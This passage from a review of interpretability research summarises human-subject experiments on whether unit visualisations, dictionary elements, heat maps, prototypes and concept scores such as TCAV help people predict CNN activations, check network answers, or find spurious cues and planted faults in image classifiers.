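A unit can matter to a network's output without responding to anything a person would recognise. In the 2017 check of network dissection's labels, raters judged whether a phrase fitted a unit's responses. They could reject a bad phrase even when the responses had a clear pattern, so the check doesn't settle whether people can recognise what a unit responds to. In later experiments, people study images that activate a unit, without any phrase, and then predict how the unit will respond to new images.

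### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forced-choice test that most of these experiments adapt. Participants saw nine images on one side of the screen that strongly activate a unit of Inception V1, and nine on the other side that activate it as little as possible. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, appeared between the two sets. Participants had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. They also rated their confidence and learned after each trial whether they were right.

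The strongly activating images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic preferred images. The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a person recognises the pattern in a share k of the trials and otherwise does as well as someone who never saw the reference images, whose accuracy is b. Then

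accuracy = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (accuracy − b)/(1 − b).

With a baseline b of 50%, the formula implies that people recognised the pattern in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. The formula is crude because a person can partly recognise a pattern, but it helps in comparing tests with different baselines.

Borowski and colleagues had included photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them than with synthetic images. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, gave the same ranking. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image. When they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images.

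Participants who knew convolutional networks well did no better than those who didn't. Participants scored only slightly higher on units that earlier researchers had singled out as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Selecting units made little difference in this test, although critics had worried that published synthetic images show only the best ones.

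One objection is that the two new images were always photographs, which gave photographs an advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that the test should use natural images because people want to know how units behave on them. This is a fair answer if the aim is to find the more useful reference images, but participants may still have been matching photographs by general resemblance, without knowing what the unit responded to. Two remarks in the paper hint at this. Three participants said the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions, and the researchers admit they were often surprised when people found the right answer.

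### Covering part of a photograph

When two things often occur together in photographs, such as a dog and a tennis ball, a synthetic image should show which one the unit responds to. The forced-choice test may not measure this advantage, because a person can pick the right photograph by looking for either one.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on the same network. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel-wide square covering a different spot. One square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

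Each group of 50 crowd workers saw one type of reference image. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and 60% with no reference images. Photographs worked as well as synthetic images, at 66% to 67%, as did a mixture of the two and photographs in which everything except the most important patch was blurred. The paper's two first authors also took the test, as experts, and no type of image was clearly better for them either.

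Without reference images, participants knew nothing about the unit but still did better than chance. They probably assumed that the unit responds to the main object in the photograph and chose the copy that left more of it visible. With b at 60%, the formula gives a k of about 18% for synthetic images, so participants got the answer from the references in fewer than one trial in five.

The two experiments measure different kinds of knowledge. Someone may see that a unit's images all contain dogs, and pick the right photograph nine times out of ten, without knowing which part of the dog activates the unit. A person needs that second kind of knowledge to predict how a change to the image will affect the network, and neither type of reference image provided much of it.

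### Nine networks and no gain from scale

Inception V1 (GoogLeNet) is small by later standards. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore ran the forced-choice test on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

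There were two reasons to expect units in larger networks to be easier to interpret. Networks trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's, so their units might respond to things that people notice. A network with more units also has less need for superposition, so each unit could respond to fewer patterns.

The results supported neither expectation. With photographs as references, people were around 80% accurate for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks could have been due to chance. People did worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, the newest designs, than with GoogLeNet. The networks' own ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no clear relationship with how well people did.

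Photographs worked better than synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared the two. Synthetic images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were the better of the two for both networks. The researchers made no synthetic images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method.

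A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. The new photographs were ones that drew very strong or very weak responses from each unit, and Zimmermann and colleagues report that accuracy fell dramatically when they used less extreme ones. The drop matters because a unit's strongest responses account for little of its effect on the network, as Oikarinen and Weng found.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the crowd workers with a program. It measures how similar each new photograph looks to the reference images and uses this to predict the right answer (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*). The program's scores correlated strongly with people's. Most networks had many interpretable units, and the differences between networks came mainly from how many very uninterpretable units they had.

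Because the program can do the task using only visual similarity, people may be able to do it that way too.

### Answering by elimination

Suppose a unit responds to fish scales. Its strongly activating photographs all show fish, and its weakly activating ones might all show dogs. If one of the new photographs shows a fish and the other a dog, anyone can choose correctly without noticing the scales. Colin and colleagues call this a semantic confound, because people can answer by sorting the photographs into familiar categories. In one trial, people could answer just by seeing that the unit didn't respond to monkeys, although it was hard to say what the strongly activating images had in common.

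To control for this, they matched the categories on the two sides of the screen. They looked up the ImageNet labels of the nine strongly activating images, then searched the 400 images that activated the unit least for nine with the same labels. If there weren't enough, they used WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, to find broader matches. They found matches for all but one unit, which they left out. But after looking through the trials, they judged that the control had only partly solved the problem.

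Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how accurately people perform without useful reference images. They used the original test but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

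In the 2023 experiment, the ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from the old scores and find that the ranking reverses. But a higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement, and the formula for k accounts for this.

| Network | Score in 2023 | Baseline | Difference (points) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 | 57.5% |
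| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 | 56.9% |

Subtracting the baseline puts the transformer ahead, while using k leaves the two networks practically tied. The safest conclusion is that the older test can't rank them. The same problem weakens the finding that scale brings no gain, because the 2026 paper gives baselines for only two of the nine networks. Those two baselines differ by more than six points, twice the difference between the networks' original scores.

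### Single units against dictionary elements

In their 2024 paper, Colin and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people recognise the patterns behind dictionary elements more easily than those behind single units. They took 80 units from ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16 and found a matching dictionary element for each. For each unit, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most, used CRAFT to break down the layer's activations on those photographs into ten elements, and kept the element that was most often the strongest. If a unit responds to several unrelated patterns, the element should ideally respond to only one of them.

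The study recruited 481 people, who gave 16,835 responses, and 392 of them completed the experiments successfully. Each person saw either units or dictionary elements. The second and third experiments included the category control.

| Experiment | Network | Categories matched | Accuracy, single units | Accuracy, dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
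| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with dictionary elements in all three experiments. In ResNet50, matching the categories widened the gap from 4.7 points to 8.9. This would make sense if elimination had mostly been helping people with units whose pattern they couldn't see. But different people took part in each experiment, so some of the change may be due to chance.

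The advantage of dictionary elements over single units was larger in deeper layers. Accuracy with dictionary elements rose with depth, with a correlation of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For single units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

A dictionary element could be easy to recognise but irrelevant to the network's answer. To check this, Colin and colleagues used gradients to estimate how strongly each unit or element affected the class score. They found no significant difference between units and elements in ResNet50, and slightly more influence from the elements in VGG16. Gradient estimates are weaker evidence than an ablation, but these results suggest that the elements weren't easier to recognise merely because they were unimportant.

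Klindt and colleagues had only an automatic score as evidence that a well-chosen combination of units can be easier to interpret than a single unit. These experiments add direct evidence from people. But part of the advantage may come from the method, because the factorisation finds patterns that recur across similar activations, which may help make an element's top images look coherent. Colin and colleagues also learned each element from photographs that already activated one particular unit, so they leave open how people would do with elements learned from all of a layer's activations, the usual way to train sparse autoencoders.

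### Why single units can mislead when comparing networks

ResNet50 (76.2%) and VGG16 (77.1%) were about equally interpretable when judged by single units. With dictionary elements, ResNet50 was significantly more interpretable, at 85.1% against 81.5% for VGG16. In the automated test of 2024, which used single units, VGG16 had scored higher, at 89.3% against 87.4% for ResNet50.

To explain this, Colin and colleagues measured how closely the dictionary elements line up with single units. For an element whose weights on the p units of a layer are d₁ to dₚ, the score is

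alignment = (√p − Σ|dᵢ| / √Σdᵢ²) / (√p − 1).

In a layer with four units, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) give an alignment of 1, since the element is a single unit. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0) give 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0. The average alignment was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's elements are spread over its units somewhat more evenly. Looking at ResNet50's units one at a time therefore makes its patterns seem less recognisable than they are.

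Colin and colleagues read the lower alignment as a sign of more superposition. But a network could also score low because its patterns are rotated away from the units' axes, as in the rotation test, even if it represents no more patterns than it has units. The measure can't distinguish the two. Either way, comparing networks by their single units doesn't separate how recognisable their patterns are from how well those patterns line up with the units. The 2023 comparison of nine networks and the 2017 ranking of designs by their number of unique detectors both have this weakness. It is hard to tell from two networks how much this changes the rankings.

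### Pointing and describing

In the 2026 paper, Colin and colleagues replace the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong photograph to eliminate, and use them to compare six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of data and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

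For each model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a late layer. They then selected the three dictionary elements that mattered most to the model's prediction for each of 559 photographs of different kinds of object. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different elements per model. For each element, participants saw a synthetic preferred image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active.

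In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the element to be active. The score depends on how bright the heat map is at that place. If p is the share of pixels no brighter than the one clicked, and m is the share no brighter than the map's average, then

score = 0.5 × p/m if p is less than m, and
score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on the brightest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average brightness scores 0.5. Suppose one small bright spot raises the heat map's average so much that 80% of the pixels are darker than average. A click on a pixel brighter than 90% of the others then scores 0.75. On a more diffuse map, where only half the pixels are darker than average, a click on a pixel of the same rank scores 0.9.

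Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, which is only approximately right because random clicks average 0.5 on the diffuse map but 0.35 on the map with the bright spot.

In the second task, participants wrote a short description of what the element responds to and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A program based on CLIP scored each description's plausibility by comparing it with small crops from the nine photographs, taken where the element was most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong element would have an average plausibility score of 0.19. Another program measured agreement, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same element.

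The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the average confidence and the median scores for clicks (multiplied by 100), plausibility and agreement.

| Model | Learned from | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
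| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B is the same size as the four foundation models and beat all of them on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Using a CLIP model to judge descriptions could have biased the comparison, but six other programs also rated ViT-B's descriptions more plausible than any foundation model's.

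The click scores are more sensitive to the scoring method. Colin and colleagues first scored the clicks against heat maps from RISE, an attribution method. When they scored the same clicks against heat maps from another attribution method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. This test of internal directions thus relies on an attribution method to determine which clicks are correct, so any errors in the heat maps become errors in the scores.

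Colin and colleagues also tested whether dictionary elements are stable, which is disputed. They trained a second autoencoder for each model, starting from different random weights, and looked for a similar direction for every original element. They found one for 84% of the elements in DINOv2 but only 50% in CLIP. Leaving out the elements without a match changed no model's click score by more than 3.3 points, so instability had little effect on these averages over hundreds of elements. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to explain a prediction with one particular element.

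### Feeling sure and being right

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's elements, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. In general, confidence correlated only weakly with how plausible people's descriptions were (0.34) and how well they agreed with one another (0.30).

People can therefore look at an element's top images, settle on a description and be confident in it even when it is wrong. This is a reason to distrust demonstrations that rely on a few striking images with a seemingly obvious pattern. In related work from 2020, Borowski and colleagues found that people varied widely in how intuitive they found the synthetic images, even though the images helped them predict activations.

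Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that predict a model's scores. Models whose elements were active in small, well-defined regions did better, with correlations of 0.91 for clicks, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. So did models that agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Performance at classifying images, outlining objects or grouping the regions that belong to one object did not correlate significantly with any of the three scores. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

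With only six models, each of these correlations has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation between plausibility and performance at outlining objects was −0.77, which is not significant but would indicate a strong trade-off if it held in more models. The experiment neither establishes nor rules out a trade-off between capability and interpretability.

The positive results also need caution because the paper reports more than 30 correlations of this kind, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Colin and colleagues also used the same RISE heat maps to measure how small and well defined the active regions are, to score the clicks, and to choose the crops for judging plausibility. Some of the very high correlations may reflect this overlap. The agreement score, which has the lowest correlation of the three, is less affected because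 it compares only people's descriptions.

### Can automatic measures replace people?

Testing every element of a large dictionary with people would take a very long time, so researchers usually rely on automatic measures. In 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues checked one such measure, their caption-based score, against people. The language model had worked from captions, so 16 people did the same job from the photographs for two elements, one that responds to branches and one that responds to water.

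People first named the pattern from five photographs marked with the element's activations. They then predicted how active the element would be in each part of ten more photographs, on a scale from 0 to 2. For each photograph, the researchers correlated the predictions with the real activations. People and the language model tended to do well on the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.62 between their results, but this was based on only 14 photographs and had a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

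The language model also predicted activations better than people did. Its predictions had a correlation with the real activations of 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. A high automatic score may therefore mean that a language model can predict an element's activations when many people can't. Most participants could also name the patterns for both elements, so the check doesn't show whether the score works for elements that people find confusing, which a measure of interpretability most needs to detect.

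Even this score, with its limited validation, did not correlate strongly with any of the other six measures in the study. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts. All three pairs involved the sparsity of the codes or the geometry of the dictionary, and none included either of the two measures designed to capture interpretability.

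Those two measures can differ on whether single units or dictionary elements are easier to interpret. Chiaburu and colleagues compared them on the final layer of DINOv2, using photographs of birds.

| What they scored | Similarity of the activating images | Score from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.060 | 0.28 |
| Dictionary elements | 0.050 | 0.35 |

The caption score favours dictionary elements, as people did in the forced-choice experiments on ResNet50 and VGG16, while the similarity measure favours single units.

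## Which kind of explanation helps people predict or check a network?

Someone can recognise the pattern each hidden unit responds to and still be unable to predict the network's answer. Suppose a network answers "wolf" when 3 × snow + muzzle exceeds 2 and "husky" otherwise, with each pattern's strength measured from 0 to 1. A person could learn what the snow and muzzle units respond to by looking at the images that activate them most. Shown a husky standing in snow, they would probably still predict "husky", because those images don't show that snow alone is enough for the network to answer "wolf". A heat map shows that the background mattered, but not which feature of it did.

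Researchers measure how useful an explanation is by showing it to people and asking them to do a task, such as predicting the network's next answer, deciding whether an answer is right or finding a fault.

### Predicting the next answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to learn to imitate a network. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heat maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because people could otherwise get the answer from a map without having learned anything about the network.

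One comparison group saw no explanations. Another saw a map of the eye-catching parts of each photograph, made without the network, in case any map makes people pay more attention. After screening, each of three tasks had about 240 participants, or roughly 30 per group.

The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third was a ResNet50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's answers were wrong, so someone who always named the correct animal would score 50%. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three rounds, and an asterisk marks a significant gain over no explanation.

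| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Hiding one region at a time | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

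SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the photograph, was the only method that helped significantly in two tasks, and no method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues score each method by dividing people's accuracy with it by their accuracy without it. Grad-CAM scores 82.5/61.6 = 1.34 on the huskies, and SmoothGrad scores 1.13 on the leaves. The ratio understates the leaf result because people already did well on the leaves and had less room to improve. Grad-CAM removed about 54% of people's errors on the huskies, and SmoothGrad removed about 40% on the leaves.

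Colin and colleagues say the maps failed on foxes because a map shows where the cue is but not what it is. Knowing the location is enough when the cue is snow or grass, but not when the two classes look alike there.

They tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike the regions were, the less the maps helped, and the fox regions were very similar under every method. This supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in the network, the images and what people already knew. The experiment also didn't tell anyone what the pattern was, so it can't show that naming it would have helped.

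### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People who use a classifier often want to know whether to believe its answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help them decide, in 19 studies with 50 online workers each. It compared Grad-CAM with three networks that produce explanations by design. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a heat map. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions of the photograph with prototypes, which are stored patches of training images. A prototype comes closer than a heat map to showing what the network responds to, although it gives a picture of the feature without naming it.

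In one task, people saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the right answer. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people couldn't rely on their own knowledge. The table gives the results for photographs of birds.

| Method | Right answers people accepted | Wrong answers people accepted | Chose correctly from four, network right | Chose correctly from four, network wrong |
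|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Guessing would give 25% in the last two columns. With Grad-CAM, people did well when the network was right but no better than chance when it was wrong, which is when they most needed help. When asked which answer the network had given, however, they chose correctly in 53.6% of those cases. The maps gave them some information about the network's preference, but a map can faithfully explain a wrong answer without revealing that it is wrong.

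BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the most evidence, so someone who read the maps perfectly could identify its prediction every time. People identified it 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong. Since the maps necessarily reflect how BagNet decides, people must have had trouble reading them.

In a study by Kim and colleagues, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong answers. But the study had no group without explanations, because such a group would have had nothing to judge with the class names hidden. Its results therefore don't show whether the explanations raised trust or people would have accepted most answers anyway.

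Another weakness of the prototype results is that Kim and colleagues simplified the ProtoPNet explanation after small trials. The full version shows ten prototypes with similarity scores and weights. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes a rival test, objects that *HIVE* groups prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one matched, although many such networks don't work that way. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. Still, people's judgements of similarity had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's (0.06). A prototype can mislead viewers if the resemblance they see in it differs from the one the network uses.

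### Similar photographs as an explanation

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) included the comparison group that *HIVE* lacked. They asked 320 lay people whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the network's answer and confidence score. Some also saw a heat map, and others the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

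The heat maps came from Grad-CAM and from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the score high. Another kind of map highlighted the most noticeable object without using the network under study. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest were adversarial images.

| Shown besides the answer and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
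|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar images helped people check the network's answers significantly more than Grad-CAM heat maps did. In one example, the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet. The similar images showed three lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see the mistake. A heat map often highlights the main object whether the answer is right or wrong.

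On dog breeds, people shown similar images or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score. Two thirds of the network's answers were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have scored about 67%, better than any group. With the adversarial dogs, adding any explanation tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes. This result is better evidence than *HIVE*'s that explanations can raise trust without raising accuracy, because the comparison group saw the same kind of photographs and confidence scores.

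An even split between correct, mistaken and adversarial answers is unlike ordinary use, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs, with correct and mistaken answers in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, the best automatic rule for accepting answers by their confidence was 80.8% accurate. People who saw the confidence score were 84.8% accurate, and those who also saw a heat map beat the automatic rule by 6 to 8 percentage points. That range includes a map made without the network, so the heat maps may have helped mainly by drawing people's eyes to the object rather than by explaining the network.

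When the network's right and wrong answers on dog images appeared in their natural proportions, people given a heat map scored 81.1%, below the automatic rule, and people given similar images scored 82.9%, slightly above it. So even the harm from similar images depends on how many of the network's answers are wrong.

Explanations that show similar images also use hidden units. Nguyen and colleagues chose the images by comparing activations in the last convolutional layer, so the choice reflects which images the network represents similarly. But the images don't show which units made them similar, and the viewer has to guess what they have in common.

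### Lay people and experts

Most of these experiments tested online workers, and there are few results for experts. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The five who used Grad-CAM answered 102 of 150 questions correctly (68.0%), and the six who used similar images answered 138 of 180 correctly (76.7%). Lay people had also done better with similar images, and knowing how Grad-CAM works gave the experts no visible advantage. But with so few people, the gap could be due to chance, and no experts did the task without an explanation.

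Experts in the subject of the photographs may need different help from experts in networks. *HIVE* used bird photographs because its participants didn't know birds well, and it calls for further tests with people such as bird experts.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the TCAV paper, is the only one of these papers that consulted a subject expert, a doctor who looked at TCAV scores for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. The scores showed that one kind of aneurysm counted towards the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe one. The network often graded mild cases too severely, and the doctor said she would like it to give that sign less weight for the mild grade. The concept explanation let her state a medical objection in her own terms. This is encouraging, but one doctor without a comparison group can't show that TCAV works better than a heat map.

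### Useful maps and faithful maps

Automatic tests of heat maps do not appear to predict how useful the maps are, so developers probably cannot rely on them in place of experiments with people. Colin and colleagues compared the usefulness of heat map methods with their scores on one such test, the deletion test. Methods that scored well were not more useful, and some of the least useful methods had among the best scores.

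Nguyen and colleagues tried three scores for how well a map covers the object people had outlined. None correlated above 0.22 with people's accuracy. This is less surprising given that a network may rely on the background, in which case a good map should miss the object.

*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) shows how a heat map can help people without giving them much information about the network. Biessmann and Refiano covered photographs of happy and angry faces, leaving only the pixels a heat map ranked highest, and asked 62 online workers to name the emotion. With 6% to 15% of the pixels visible, people were almost twice as likely to give an answer instead of "I don't know" when guided backpropagation ranked the pixels as when the plain gradient did.

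Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same pictures when the weights are random, so it may have done better here because it preserves the outlines of the face. Biessmann and Refiano also found that automatic scores didn't rank the methods consistently and were a poor guide to how much each one helped people. But their task was to recognise a face, so the results can't show which map best conveys what the network relied on.

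### Finding a false cue

A false cue is something in the training images that predicts the label but has no real connection with it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. To test whether people can find one, researchers need a network whose cue they already know.

The TCAV paper describes networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. In one training set the caption always matched the photograph, and in another it was random. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed whether they relied on the picture or the caption.

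Fifty online workers then looked at heat maps from integrated gradients or SmoothGrad and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one method gave people the right impression, the other didn't, and someone looking at a single map can't tell whether it is misleading.

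TCAV scores closely matched the networks' real behaviour. A later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), says people who saw TCAV scores were almost always right. But according to the original paper, people judged only heat maps, and TCAV was checked by computation. The experiment is therefore good evidence against those heat maps but weak evidence that people do better with concepts.

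In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) showed people both kinds of explanation. They asked 200 participants to rate whether they would recommend networks that name dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the networks relied on a false cue, and the researchers warned only one of two groups about possible false cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced an answer, or only the network's answers. The table gives the median ratings.

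| Shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | False cue, no warning | False cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered its rating from 4 to 3, a significant difference. Adebayo and colleagues call the explanations ineffective because a 3 is not a rejection. That is fair for anyone deciding whether to use the network, though the explanations did make people somewhat more doubtful.

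Heat maps may not have helped more because a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relied on it. For dog photographs that contained a tag, the researchers compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Across four attribution methods, the similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and from 0.73 to 0.81 for networks that ignored it.

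TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but researchers have to choose the right concept to test. When they left out the false cue and compared only the scores for legitimate concepts, they could not tell the faulty network from the sound one. Both TCAV and the heat maps also worked poorly when the cue was a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting cues nobody knows about in advance, and it proposes a score for how well an explanation method does so. A high score would mean the explanations contain a trace of the cue, but a person would still have to notice the trace and understand what it meant.

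### Finding a planted fault

Neither heat maps nor maximally activating images can reveal a cue that appears in no available photograph. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares attribution with methods that synthesise images. The researchers planted 12 faults in a ResNet50. For example, a smiley-face patch made the network label an image "bullfrog", and a fork anywhere in a photograph could make it label the photograph "cicada".

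A computer test scored 16 attribution methods on photographs that already contained a planted patch, measuring how well each method's map matched the patch's location. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. The synthesis methods had no access to such photographs. People looked at the images these methods produced and chose the cause of the fault from eight options, with 100 participants for each of nine methods. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better, but none reached 50% on average.

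Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis is more useful than heat maps, even though it starts with less information. But the comparison is indirect, because people never saw the heat maps and the two tests have no common score. The quality of a heat map might not predict whether a person looking at it would recognise a smiley face.

The researchers also tested images made from hidden units. For each fault, they picked the ten units in the second-to-last layer that did most to raise the score for the wrong answer, and for each unit they synthesised an image that strongly activates it. These images helped people less than images synthesised for the output unit. Casper and colleagues think this is because the network recognises a patch or a fork through a combination of units, and each unit's image also shows features unrelated to the fault. This result counts against searching for faults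 one unit at a time, at least with synthetic images. Dictionary elements might work better, but the researchers did not test them.

### Heat maps and concepts on the same task

Few experiments have given people heat maps and concept explanations for the same task, though this would be the most direct way to settle the question. One, a study of false cues by Adebayo and colleagues, favours TCAV, but only when people had been warned and only for one kind of task.

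*CRAFT* also tested explanations made from dictionary elements on the husky, leaf and fox tasks, where earlier results for heat maps allow a comparison. It presents the experiments as a demonstration that the method is useful. A full *CRAFT* explanation combines examples of each concept with a map of where it appears, so an advantage over ordinary heat maps could come from the concepts, the location or both. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that one group saw only the concepts, to separate these effects. This design is better than comparing scores from unrelated studies, but the method was tested by its inventors, who are not the most neutral judges of it.

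Concept explanations do not always help. Colin and colleagues describe another group's experiment, which used artificial images so that the properties biasing the network were known. Neither concept explanations nor altered versions of the images helped people identify those properties more than no explanation did.

More recent experiments have mostly not made this comparison. In the March 2026 version of their forced-choice study, Colin and colleagues still describe direct human comparisons of single units with dictionary elements as limited. Their own experiments didn't ask anyone to predict a network's answer or find its mistakes. None of the experiments on prediction and checking gave people the labels that network dissection assigns to single units.

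## Must one choose between the two?

Experiments with people have not settled which kind of explanation is more useful, so researchers also disagree on principle about what an explanation should describe. Some think it should describe only features of the image, others think it has to describe what happens inside the network, and a third group thinks the choice depends on who is asking and what they want to know.

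### The case for staying with the image

People who receive a network's answer have usually seen the image but know nothing about the network. If an explanation highlights a spot on a scan, a radiologist can disagree and say why. The radiologist can't do that with "Unit 210 was active" until someone translates it into something visible.

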